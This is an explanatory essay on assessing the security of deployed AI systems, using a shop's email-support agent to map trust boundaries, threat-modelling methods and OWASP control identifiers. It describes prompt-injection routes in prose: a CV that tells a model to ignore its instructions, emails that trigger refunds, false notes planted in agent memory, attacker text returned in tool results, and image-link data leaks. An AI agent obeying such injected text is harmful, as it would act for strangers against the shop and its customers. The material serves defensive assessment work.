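# Security readiness assessment of deployed AI systems and the controls at their trust boundaries

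## What readiness, external assessment and trust boundaries mean

A security readiness assessment is a check made before an outside party tests, audits or certifies a computer system. It is meant to show whether the outside work can go ahead and would yield useful results. For AI systems, one common way to do this is to map the points where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and to identify what protects each point. A point without working protection is a sign that the system is not ready.

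A deployed AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools, identities and people through which an organisation uses it in production. For example, when a shop puts a customer-service assistant on its website, the large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, is one part of the system. The other parts include the chat window, the database of orders, the account the assistant's software uses to read that database, and the employee who takes over when a customer complains, and most of what an attacker would want lies in these other parts.

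An assistant that only writes replies can mislead a customer but cannot move money. Many deployments also let the model issue tool calls, which are requests for other software to perform an action, such as a query, a payment or a shell command. An AI system that chooses and carries out actions in this way is called an agent. The model only writes the request, so the ordinary software that runs it can also block it.

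### Trust boundaries and named controls

*Template* (Meier, Mackman and Wastell, 2005), a Microsoft form for recording threats to a web application, defined a trust boundary as a location where the level of trust changes. For AI deployments, it helps to define the term slightly more fully, as a place where data, control or identity passes between parts of a system that the owner trusts to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the line between the public internet and a private network and the line between two containers on the same machine. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication (checking who is calling) and authorisation (checking whether they may do this), and the receiving side may have to validate or block the incoming data.

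A familiar case is a web server that passes a request to a database. *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an archived guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses a college library website as its example. A student types a book title into the search page. The web server turns the title into a query and sends it to the database, which also holds the personal details of every library user. The database trusts the web server's account and runs what that account sends, without dealing with the student directly.

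That trust is the weak point. If the server pastes the student's text straight into the query, a malicious student can type a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, and the database will run it with the web server's authority. Engineers call this SQL injection. One remedy is the parameterised query, in which the server sends the command and the student's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Another is to restrict the database account. The library in the OWASP example has one account that can only read and another that can also write, so a search that runs under the first cannot alter a record even if an injection succeeds. The restricted account reduces the blast radius, meaning the harm that remains possible once an attacker has compromised a component, but it does not stop the attack.

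Both remedies are controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, limit or detect a defined harm. A *named* control also has an identifier or agreed name, a stated place in the system, an owner and a way to check it. For example, "Parameterised queries on the search form, which the web team maintains and an automated injection test checks every night" describes a named control. "The database is locked down" may be true, but it doesn't describe a named control because it gives no owner or way to check it.

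*Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, calls trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of a system diagram. In its example, a data flow between a program and a database looks safe because it sits wholly inside one boundary. But if the database is on a different machine from the program that writes to it, the flow needs about as much scrutiny as one that arrives from the internet.

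A trust boundary on a diagram marks where protection is needed, but that protection may not exist. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports that at Microsoft "security boundary" has in practice come to mean a trust boundary that the company has defended robustly over a long period. With language models, existing protection falls unusually far short of what is needed.

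### The boundary that a language model does not enforce

An application sends an LLM a sequence of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) explains that the system message carries the operator's policies and tool instructions, and sometimes passwords, which should not be there. User messages, retrieved documents and tool results are untrusted because an attacker can influence them. The paper places the application's trust boundary between the system message and these untrusted inputs.

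This resembles the library until the input arrives. The application then joins all the messages into one stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. The role labels are part of that stream. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes current models as passing every input through one shared layer with no separation of privilege.

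Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system because the recruiter feeds the CV to the model. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

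Engineers have solved the confusion between data and commands in earlier systems. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how callers could once whistle control tones down a telephone line because voices and control signals shared a channel. A new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Parameterised queries similarly separate commands from data in databases. David C argues that no such fix is available for current LLMs. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas an LLM treats both as text from which to predict the next token.

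He therefore prefers the comparison with a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority on that party's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable". If the LLM can call tools, an injection could at worst let the attacker do anything those tools allow.

Researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data, with partial success. The most common approach is to train the model on conflicting instructions until it ranks the system message above the user and the user above retrieved text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* describes this hierarchy as a training objective and a behavioural expectation, not an architectural guarantee. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) adds tags that label each piece of input as an instruction,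 data or a document, and a separate execution block that points to the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The model should then treat anything labelled as data as material to read, even if it is worded as a command. However, the model also learns this behaviour through training, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that delimiters and role labels are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

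*Multi-Stream LLMs* changes the architecture instead. The researchers trained two small open models, of about 4 and 7 billion parameters, once with all text in a single stream and once with the system message, user input and reply in separate streams. The paper reports that separation kept injected instructions from overriding the system message, without special security training. However, both versions remained vulnerable in a game where the attacker could try repeatedly to extract a hidden secret. The result is encouraging, but it comes from laboratory tests on small models, and an owner cannot yet cite it as protection for a product.

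The owner therefore has to look for controls around the model. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning conventional software that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model writes. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### What outside assessors deliver

An external assessment is one that a party independent of the system's owner carries out. Four kinds are common, and buyers mix them up.

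NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as a way to gain assurance in a system's security by attempting to breach some or all of it with an adversary's tools and techniques. The specialists who run the test produce a list of weaknesses. Under the UK government's guidance for its own digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a third-party tester's report should explain how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it.

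A red-team exercise starts from a goal. PwC's *Ethical hacking* gives the examples of reaching a critical application or stealing privileged credentials, by whatever combination of routes works. A penetration tester tries to cover the agreed scope, while a red team needs only one path to the target. What the client learns is how far the attackers got and whether its own staff noticed and responded. (AI developers also use "red teaming" more loosely, for attempts to coax harmful output from a model. An owner who buys one and expects the other will be disappointed.)

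An audit compares the system, or the organisation behind it, with written requirements. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff, examines samples and may run technical tests, then reports which requirements the evidence supports. An attacker may still exploit a weakness that the standard doesn't cover. In certification, a certification body formally attests that the organisation or product conforms, usually based on an audit, and issues a certificate that customers can rely on within its stated scope. For example, a certificate for a company's management processes gives a customer little information about one particular chatbot.

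### Ready to deploy, ready to be assessed, secure

A system can be ready for release, ready for an assessor, or secure, and none of these implies the others.

Readiness to deploy is a judgement about whether a system is fit for use, and security is one of several factors. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposed a framework for military AI with five gates: alignment with commanders' intent, confidence justified by testing, governance, data, and user preparation. A commander needs answers on all five, but an auditor needs only a few of them to begin an assessment. Conversely, a low-stakes internal tool may be fit for release without any external assessment.

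A system is ready to be assessed when the scope of the assessment is clear, the necessary documents exist, and someone has the authority to approve the test. The UK government's guidance requires explicit consent from any third-party supplier whose software a test will cover, so a company that rents its model from another firm may have a well-built system that testers may not yet lawfully attack. Particular schemes add their own entry conditions. A system with weak controls can still be ready if its owner can state what each control is supposed to do, because a tester can then show the owner which controls fail.

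No assessment settles whether a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues observe that a team that has mitigated every known threat to every component can argue that its system is secure but cannot prove it, because threats often appear only when components are combined. A penetration test that finds nothing shows only that its testers did not get in within the time and scope they had.

### The working rule and its limits

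We infer that trust boundaries matter to readiness because, if nobody can name the control at a boundary, an external assessment will probably find only what the owner could have found there without help.

Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, an entry on a software testers' website, compares penetration testing with a financial audit, in which the finance team tracks income and spending from day to day and an external auditor checks that the team's processes are good enough. On this view, penetration testing gives assurance about how an organisation finds its own vulnerabilities, and should not be the main way of finding them. Thomas Murray, a consultancy, quotes the NCSC as saying that "in an ideal world" organisations "should know" what the testers will find. A test is informative when it confirms or contradicts something the owner believed. If the owner has no control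 in mind, there is no belief to test, and the owner pays a specialist to document a gap that an afternoon with the system diagram would have exposed.

This is a working rule, not the text of a standard, though some standards contain parts of it. Requirement 1.1.4 of version 4 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard has the reviewer verify that the owner has documented and justified all the application's trust boundaries, but only at the upper two of its three verification levels. Neither that requirement, Microsoft's advice on boundary crossings nor the NCSC's remark about foreknowledge makes a named control at every boundary the test of readiness. That last step is inference. Under the rule, a boundary without a named control shows that a system is not ready, but naming a control at every boundary does not show that it is, because a control with a name, an owner and a place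 on the diagram may still not work.

There are reasons to apply the rule gently. A small company without security staff may learn of a gap fastest from an outsider, although a design review would be a cheaper way to find it than a simulated attack. A control may also exist without anyone involved knowing about it. For example, a cloud provider's default setting may already block the traffic that worries the assessor. An owner's failure to name a control is therefore a reason to check whether one exists before reaching a verdict. And because boundaries are partly a matter of judgement, an owner who draws few of them will look ready simply because there are few controls to name.

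Language models make the rule even harder to apply. No known control reliably enforces the line between an operator's instructions and a retrieved document, so applying the rule literally there would fail every LLM deployment. It is more useful to look at a later boundary and ask what stops an injected instruction that gets through from triggering a payment.

As of July 2026, the field was still asking for an agreed assessment procedure, which might make such rules of thumb unnecessary. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, 14 of whom took part in a workshop that scored possible priorities. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. They were not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, a separate list that weighs importance against the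 effort required and the work already under way. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second on that list.

According to the agenda, standards have multiplied faster than ways to verify compliance with them. There are no agreed procedures that regulators can use to audit companies or that companies can use to demonstrate their security. There is also no consensus on what to test, and many AI-specific attacks have no reliable testing tool. The agenda focuses mainly on frontier developers, who must protect their models from hostile states, so not all of it applies to a shop with a chatbot. However, it finds that organisations that deploy other companies' AI systems cannot reliably assess their suppliers' security, which clearly applies to such a shop.

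Three of the authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments, and they disclose that the company could profit if others adopt the recommendations. RAND, the research institute that employs several of the other authors, had the paper independently reviewed and gave the reviewers the full disclosure. The workshop's participants produced only the rankings, and individual authors wrote the analysis behind each item. The diagnosis is best read as informed opinion from people close to the work.

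Gekker and colleagues call for empirical studies of whether assessment protocols identify real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well go on to have fewer incidents. Of their requests, this would be the hardest to dismiss as salesmanship, because the findings could embarrass assessors.

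## How to find the trust boundaries of an AI deployment

An assessor can find a system's trust boundaries in four steps. The assessor lists the components and the identities they act under, draws how data flows between them, marks each point where the level of trust changes, and records what passes there and what the receiving side assumes. Microsoft's engineers developed most of this procedure for ordinary software, and it needs a few additions for agents.

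### Components and identities

Suppose a shop replaces its website assistant with an agent that answers customer email. The agent reads whatever arrives at the support address. It looks up order histories, help articles and its own short notes on earlier cases in a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning. It can issue refunds through the shop's payment service. It sends replies through another company's server, which it reaches over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that links AI applications to external tools and data sources. Staff manage the agent from an admin console.

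The assessor's list should also include the language model, which the shop rents from an outside provider; the runtime, a program that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls; and a log that records what happened.

The list of identities is just as important. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers from a company that sells agents, advises them to distinguish the responsible user from the agent, its runtime and its task. A customer who asks about an order is entitled to see that order, but the agent's account on the vector store can read every customer's orders. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, an online guide to assessing agents, treats this as a confused-deputy problem, in which an agent that logs in with its own service account may cross boundaries that the user making the request should not.

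### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. In the version Hernan and colleagues describe, a circle stands for a running program, two parallel lines for stored data, a one-way arrow for data in motion, and a rectangle for a person or system at the edge. Microsoft added a dotted line for the trust boundary. Shostack (2008) writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that the company chose these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because a great many attacks on software involve data flowing through the system. A typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, while the diagram for the support agent needs about a dozen.

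Shostack defined the rectangle as something outside the owner's control. By that definition, the customers, the mail company's server and the model provider are all rectangles. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a fictional company that collects accounting files from its sales staff's laptops. Their first diagram showed the programs on the laptops in detail, but the improved one showed each laptop only as an outside party, because an attacker can send a file without using the company's program. Likewise, the shop has no guarantee that the mail server runs the code its supplier describes.

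Two of their rules of thumb are especially useful for agents. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it, and a program must carry data between a person and a disk. Their first diagram showed sales figures going into a database but nobody reading them, because the customer hadn't mentioned the readers. For the support agent, the first rule means asking who writes to the vector store. The agent writes the notes, but it bases them on customers' emails, so a stranger can influence the store without an account on it.

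*Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, which makes it hard to classify in a data flow diagram. Drawing the model, the runtime and the memory as separate elements removes much of the confusion. But the model chooses its next action, so nobody can tell from the diagram which flow it will use. The assessor should therefore draw every flow that the agent's tools and credentials permit, including those that the intended workflow never uses.

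### Checking each element with STRIDE

Once the diagram is drawn, the assessor asks what could go wrong at each element. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams six categories of threat to check for, whose initials spell STRIDE. The memo appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade.

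| Category | What happens | Example with the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker passes as another user or system | A stranger writes from a forged customer address |
| Tampering | An attacker changes data, or gets a trusted party to change it | An email leads the agent to save a false note |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because no record traces it to them | No log shows which email led to a refund |
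| Information disclosure | Someone obtains information they have no right to see | The agent quotes one customer's address to another |
| Denial of service | An attacker makes the system unavailable or unusable | A flood of long emails exhausts the agent's capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | An injected instruction triggers a refund that only staff may grant |

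Not every STRIDE category applies to every element. Hernan and colleagues check data flows and data stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, and programs for all six. Shostack reports that the list grew out of an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities and replaced brainstorming sessions, which had problems with completeness and repeatability. He does not claim that it suits every organisation. In conference slides, Shostack (2008) recommends applying STRIDE at least to every element that touches a trust boundary.

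The exercise can also expose gaps in the diagram. When Hernan and colleagues examined the list of sales staff in their example, they noticed that nobody had specified how the staff would prove who they were.

### Marking the boundaries and recording what crosses them

Where to draw a trust boundary depends on what counts as a change of trust. In his 2008 paper, Shostack placed boundaries where the two sides have different privilege levels. In Microsoft's *threat modeling once again*, a difference in privilege always creates a boundary, but there can also be one between components with equal privileges if one doesn't trust the other. AI Engineer's *AI security*, a guide for developers, also counts differences in who operates each side and in what each side assumes about earlier checks.

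The wider definition of a trust boundary is better for agents. The privilege test would find the admin console, which has powers that customers lack, but it could miss a note that the agent writes to the vector store and later reads back, since the same account does both.

Agentic Threat Modeling avoids relying on intuition by having the assessor group components into trust zones, such as public, application, data, privileged and external. For each pair of zones, the assessor then lists every point where data or control passes between them.

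Each crossing needs a short record of what passes, in which direction, on whose authority, and what the receiver relies on. For a refund, the agent sends an order number and an amount to the payment service using the shop's credential. The payment service relies on someone having already checked that the customer is owed the money. If the only check was the model's reading of an email, the assessor has found a serious weakness before running any test. AI Engineer would also record who can modify the value, which component enforces the rules, and what evidence would show that an action was completed and not just proposed.

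Authority is the easiest entry to get wrong, because a credential gives an agent access to a system but does not determine what it is authorized to do there. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent could pay for the renewal if the supplier and amount are within its limits, but renewing would commit the company to a new contract, which was not part of the task.

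The record for the support agent lists six boundaries. No standard prescribes this division, and another assessor might reasonably merge or split some of them.

| Boundary | What crosses it, and in which direction | On whose authority | What the receiver may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | Emails and attachments, from senders to the agent | An unverified sender's | The text is a request to answer and contains no instructions to the model |
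| Stored memory and retrieval | Notes, from the agent to the vector store; records and old notes, from the store to the agent | The agent's service account | Anything in the shop's own store is reliable |
| Third-party components | Tool descriptions and model output, from suppliers to the agent; customer text, from the agent to suppliers | The suppliers', under the shop's agreements with them | The component still behaves as it did when the shop approved it |
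| Tool calls | Requests to refund or send, from the agent to the services; results, from the services to the agent | The shop's credentials | Someone has checked that the action is justified |
| Outbound traffic | Replies and any records they contain, from the shop to outside addresses | The shop's mail account | The recipient is entitled to everything in the message |
| Administration | Instructions, permissions and credentials, from staff to the agent | The staff member's login | Whoever is logged in should have this power |

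One action can cross several of these boundaries. When the agent sends a reply, it makes a tool call, hands text to a third party and releases data to the outside world. Separate rows are still useful, because the shop might restrict which tools the agent can call but forget to restrict which addresses it can write to.

Data can also leave the system without anyone sending a message. AI Engineer describes an attack in which hidden instructions lead an assistant to write an image link with private data in the web address. The program that displays the answer fetches the image, and the request delivers the data to the attacker. If the shop's admin console loads images in the agent's drafts, this leak happens in an employee's browser before anyone presses send, so the diagram also needs an outbound arrow from that browser.

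### Tool results and stored memory

Two crossings are particularly easy to miss because nothing about them looks like a message from a stranger.

The return path of a tool call is a trust boundary. The tool's result enters the model's input, and OpenAI notes that tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions do. People miss this boundary when they think of a tool call only as something the agent does to another system and draw a single arrow outward.

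Suppose an attacker emails the shop from a domain whose mail server they run. The agent replies, and the attacker's server rejects the reply with an error message the attacker wrote. If the shop's mail supplier returns that message as the result of the tool call, the agent receives the attacker's text through a channel the shop regards as its supplier's. A filter that inspects only incoming email would miss that text. The assessor should draw two arrows for each tool, one for the call and one for the result, and ask who could have written any part of the result.

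The other is memory that the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. On Monday a customer's email claims that a manager has approved refunds to a new bank account, and the agent saves this as a note. On Thursday a different email mentions the same customer, and the agent retrieves the note, which now looks like the shop's own record that the refund was approved. Thursday's email may be harmless, in which case inspecting it would not reveal the problem.

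Ordinary diagramming habits hide this boundary. Hernan and colleagues advise modellers to collapse similar elements within one trust boundary, which is sensible for a bank of identical web servers. Applied to the agent, this advice merges Monday's session with Thursday's, and the note appears to move only within a single trusted program. The assessor can keep the boundary visible by drawing the two sessions as separate circles with the store between them. The assessor can also record the origin of each note, because a note based on a customer's email deserves no more trust than the email did, even though the agent wrote it.

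### What MAESTRO adds for agents

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a good start but doesn't cover threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, unpredictable autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents. His alternative, which the Cloud Security Alliance published, is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each:

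1. Foundation models, such as the model the shop rents.
2. Data operations, including the vector store.
3. Agent frameworks, the software used to build and run the agent.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, the machines and cloud services underneath.
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers.
7. The agent ecosystem, where the agent meets users, applications and other agents.

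The assessor assigns components to layers, examines the threats in each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker gets in through the infrastructure and plants malicious data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the model. The shop doesn't train its model, so the last step would not apply, but the planted data could still mislead its agent.

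Huang's criticism of STRIDE is only partly fair. Kohnfelder and Garg's account of tampering already included causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly, which describes the false note in the vector store well. Their categories are broad enough to cover many attacks on agents. But the word "tampering" is unlikely to remind an assessor to ask who can write to an agent's memory, and MAESTRO's lists help with that. For the support agent, MAESTRO's fifth layer would prompt the assessor to ask about the log, which may hold copies of customers' emails and be open to people who have no access to the order database.

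A layer is not a trust boundary, because layers group components by function, and components with the same function can deserve very different trust. Agentic Threat Modeling puts both the agent's runtime and MCP servers in the third layer, yet in the example the shop runs one and a supplier runs the other. Its procedure therefore has the assessor map the layers first, then identify trust boundaries in a separate phase. MAESTRO is most useful for checking that the component list is complete.

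There is little evidence that the method finds more than a careful diagram would. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) showed in *Securing Agentic AI* that the method is usable by applying its seven layers to their own prototype network-monitoring agent. Bishop Fox expects practitioners to end up using both STRIDE and MAESTRO. The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* for open peer review in June 2026. This version has ten layers in three domains instead of seven layers, so an assessment should state which version it follows.

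### OSSASAI's four boundaries

OSSASAI, the Open Security Standard for Agentic Systems, starts from trust boundaries instead of layers. Despite its name, it is a small open-source draft, at version 0.2.0, and is not known to be widely adopted. Its glossary calls the project "OWASP-like" and names an official implementation profile for one agent program, OpenClaw. Its model of those boundaries is useful to an assessor because it is compact enough to remember.

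The OSSASAI draft defines four boundaries. B1, inbound identity, covers whatever enters the agent from outside, including messages, web data and responses from other software. B2, the control plane, covers the interfaces operators use to configure and authorise the agent. B3 lies between the agent and the systems it reaches through tools. B4 surrounds local state, such as credentials, logs, memory and backups. The support agent's incoming content, administration and stored memory correspond roughly to B1, B2 and B4. Its tool calls and outbound traffic fall under B3, where the draft also places its main checks on third-party plug-ins.

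The draft also sets out how failure at one boundary spreads to others:

| Boundary | Depends on | Protects | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1: inbound identity | Configuration at B2 | B3 and B4 | Compromise of tools and local state |
| B2: control plane | Security of the operating system | B1, B3 and B4 | Complete compromise |
| B3: tools | Input from B1, configuration at B2 | B4 and external systems | Data loss or theft |
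| B4: local state | Configuration at B2, access through B3 | Credentials and data | Theft of credentials |

The dependence on B2 deserves the most attention. Elsewhere the draft describes four defences against an injected instruction that tries to steal data: an input filter, a tool policy, limits on file access and a filter on outbound traffic. All four depend on configuration, so an attacker who steals an administrator's password can switch them off together. The draft's claim that they have no single point of failure is therefore true, at best, of an attacker who can only send text. The assessor should examine the support agent's admin console early, even though customers never touch it.

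The table also omits an attack at B4 in which a false note misleads a later session. It lists only credential theft as the consequence of failure there. OSSASAI includes the attack in a separate list of attack chains, as a route from B4 back to B1, so an assessor who copied only the table would miss it.

To estimate how much harm could follow a compromise at B3, the draft offers a formula:

Blast radius = Σ (capability score × scope factor × reversibility factor)

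The sum covers the agent's tool capabilities. A total below 10 is low, 10 to 50 is medium and above 50 is high. The draft gives no values for the factors, so each assessor has to invent the weights. It also gives no data to support the thresholds.

That makes the result close to arbitrary. Suppose two assessors hold the same opinion of the support agent's refund and mail tools. One rates every factor from 0 to 1, so the total for two tools cannot exceed 2 and the agent is always low-risk. The other rates from 1 to 5, scores refunds at 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 and mail at 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, and gets a total of 96, which is high-risk. On the second scale, ten harmless tools would total at least 10 and count as medium-risk. Shostack similarly criticised DREAD, a scoring method Microsoft had added to its threat modelling, for adding numbers without defining their scales, which risked making a judgement look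 like a calculation.

The descriptions of the three bands are more useful than the numbers. For instance, read-only access to a single directory is in the low band, and unrestricted shell commands are in the high band. The descriptions cover files, networks and commands but not payments, so the owner of the support agent would have to write an entry for payments.

### Reach and blast radius in OpenAI's guide

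OpenAI also uses the term blast radius but doesn't score it. Its guide separates three things that the formula combines. The *reachable surface* is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after controls are enforced. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before a person or another system must make an independent decision.

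The guide gives an example similar to the shop's, in which an agent is allowed to summarise customer cases and draft replies, but a person must approve each reply before it goes out. Approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. The assessor therefore has to examine both what the agent can read and how it can send information out.

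For the support agent, the reachable surface includes every record in the vector store, the refund service and any email address. Even if the shop requires staff approval for refunds above £100, the maximum completed effect is far more than £100, because the agent could issue a thousand refunds of £99 without approval. A limit on the total refunded would cap it. The three questions make this gap easy to see, whereas a score for the refund tool could hide it.

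OpenAI also recommends tracing paths from an input that deserves little trust to a consequential action, and identifying the independent boundary that limits the effect. This catches combinations that a check of individual elements can miss. For example, access to sensitive data and the ability to send mail may each be acceptable, but together they create a route for disclosure. OSSASAI's formula has no term for such combinations because it adds up capabilities one at a time. In the support agent, a path runs from a stranger's email through the vector store to an outgoing reply. The assessor should follow this path before any that begins with a trusted employee.

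The method still depends on judgement. Two assessors may disagree about whether a control is really enforced, and therefore about the effective blast radius. Tracing paths also will not reveal a component missing from the diagram. Once the assessor has found the boundaries, the method is a good way to decide which ones deserve the most effort.

The diagram also has to match the running system. Shostack advises reviewers in his slides to check it against the final code, and in his paper he listed automated comparison as an open research problem. Keeping the diagram accurate is harder for agents because a supplier can change them from outside. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. If the shop's mail supplier adds a tool for reading the inbox, the agent has a new source of untrusted text, and the old diagram is wrong even though the shop has not changed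 any code.

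## The standards that name controls

After documenting the boundaries, the assessor records what protects each one. Published catalogues of controls make this easier because the owner and an outside tester can both look up what a requirement means. But these catalogues are not specific to the shop's support agent, so they supply only part of what a named control needs.

### What a standard can supply

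Suppose the shop tells its assessor, "We change the agent's passwords regularly." This claim is hard to check. An identifier from a published standard would tie it to a fixed requirement, and testable wording would let two people agree from the same evidence whether the shop meets that requirement. A verification level, which grades how demanding the required controls are, would show whether this system needs the control.

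The shop has to add which of the agent's credentials the claim covers, which boundary each credential crosses, and which team would notice if a change failed to happen, because only its own staff know these details. No standard can give the location or owner of a control in a system its writers never saw, although the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue indicates what kind of company should operate each control.

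### OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* comes closest to giving an assessor ready-made names for controls. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which cover training data, input validation, changes to models, infrastructure, access control, the model supply chain, model behaviour, memory and vector databases, agents, MCP, resistance to adversarial attack, and monitoring. OWASP modelled it on its older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web applications.

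Some chapters correspond closely to one boundary of the support agent. The one on memory and vector databases applies to the agent's stored notes, and the one on MCP applies to its connection to the mail company. Others, such as the one on access control, apply across the whole diagram, because access control matters wherever one component requests an action from another.

OWASP's *序文*, the preface to a pre-release edition, explains that every requirement begins with "Verify that" and that OWASP excludes anything an assessor could not confirm by testing, inspection or audit. One requirement in version 1.0 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotating a credential means replacing it so that a stolen copy stops working. An assessor can compare the written schedule with the dates the shop issued each credential.

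With wording like this, the assessor knows what to look for but not always how much is enough. The organization sets its own schedule for replacing credentials, so even a ten-year interval would satisfy the sentence as written. Someone still has to judge whether the interval is reasonable.

OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels:

| Level | What it contains | Where OWASP recommends it |
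|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline controls | All AI applications, including low-risk internal tools |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries, high-value targets |

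OWASP advises that most production systems aim for at least Level 2. The support agent belongs at that level both because it deals with customers and because it handles their personal data.

OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a pre-release version of the AISVS chapter on agents, adds requirements at each level. At Level 1, the software that runs the agent had to hold back irreversible actions, such as financial transfers, until a person approved them. At Level 2, the approval also had to expire after a set time. At Level 3, the owner had to define and test ways to undo actions where feasible. Customers therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim to meet AISVS unless the supplier names the level.

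AISVS is also meant to be used alongside other standards. According to OWASP's preface, AISVS does not repeat what ASVS covers, such as login sessions and SQL injection. Many of the controls on the shop's admin console would have to come from ASVS, because the console is an ordinary web application. OWASP leaves governance and risk assessment methods to other frameworks.

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard considers the treatment of agents and MCP the most significant part of the standard. That part includes limits on what an agent may spend, human approval for high-impact actions, lists of permitted MCP servers, and screening of tool responses for injected instructions. Beard is a consultant at LRQA, which sells AI penetration testing and so stands to gain when clients adopt a testable standard. His emphasis still suits the support agent, whose most dangerous ability is acting on emails from strangers.

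### Why the version belongs in the identifier

The full identifier of the credential requirement is v1.0-C9.4.3, meaning version 1.0, chapter 9, section 4, requirement 3. An identifier without the version refers to the latest text. OWASP recommends including the version because identifiers can change between versions.

AISVS control numbers have already changed between draft and release. Credential rotation is 9.4.3 in the released standard, but it is 9.4.4 in both the pre-release chapter on agents and OWASP's *AI セキュリティコントロールインベントリ (AI Security Controls Inventory)*, a pre-release index of the controls. The pre-release chapter uses 9.4.3 for tamper-evident audit logs. If the shop passed "9.4.3" against that draft, it would have shown that nobody could secretly alter its logs, but a customer who looked the number up in the released standard would conclude that the shop rotates its agent's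 credentials.

The requirement changed along with its number. OWASP's draft required the owner to replace credentials on a schedule and on signs of compromise, and to revoke them quickly, all at Level 3. The released version covers only scheduled replacement. An assessor who finds an old identifier in a report therefore can't simply convert it to the new number, and has to compare the two texts and their levels.

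Chapters moved as well. Monitoring was chapter 13 of 14 in the draft but is chapter 12 in version 1.0, the number privacy had in the draft. In the abstract for a conference talk that June, OWASP (2026) was still advertising more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, over twice as many requirements as the release contains. The two pre-release texts also differ from each other. In the inventory, 9.2.3 is about reversing failed actions, while in the draft chapter it is about tying an approval to the exact action that a person approved.

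Adding "v1.0" doesn't remove all of the confusion, because the 14-chapter draft is also labelled version 1.0 in its preface. OWASP keeps each stable release in a locked folder, and an assessor who finds a control in the inventory should copy its number and wording from there. For example, the inventory lists limits on outbound traffic at 4.3.5 and 10.5.1, and both numbers need to be checked against the release before they are cited. OWASP has also begun work on version 1.01, and minor versions can add, remove or materially change requirements.

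### The AI Controls Matrix and its five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, which also published MAESTRO, maintains a broader catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. It contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The matrix extends the Alliance's catalogue for cloud services, so it covers data centres, encryption keys and business continuity as well as models. Each identifier combines a domain code with a number. For example, AIS-15 is a control on prompt injection, and STA-09 calls for a bill of materials, a list of the service's components.

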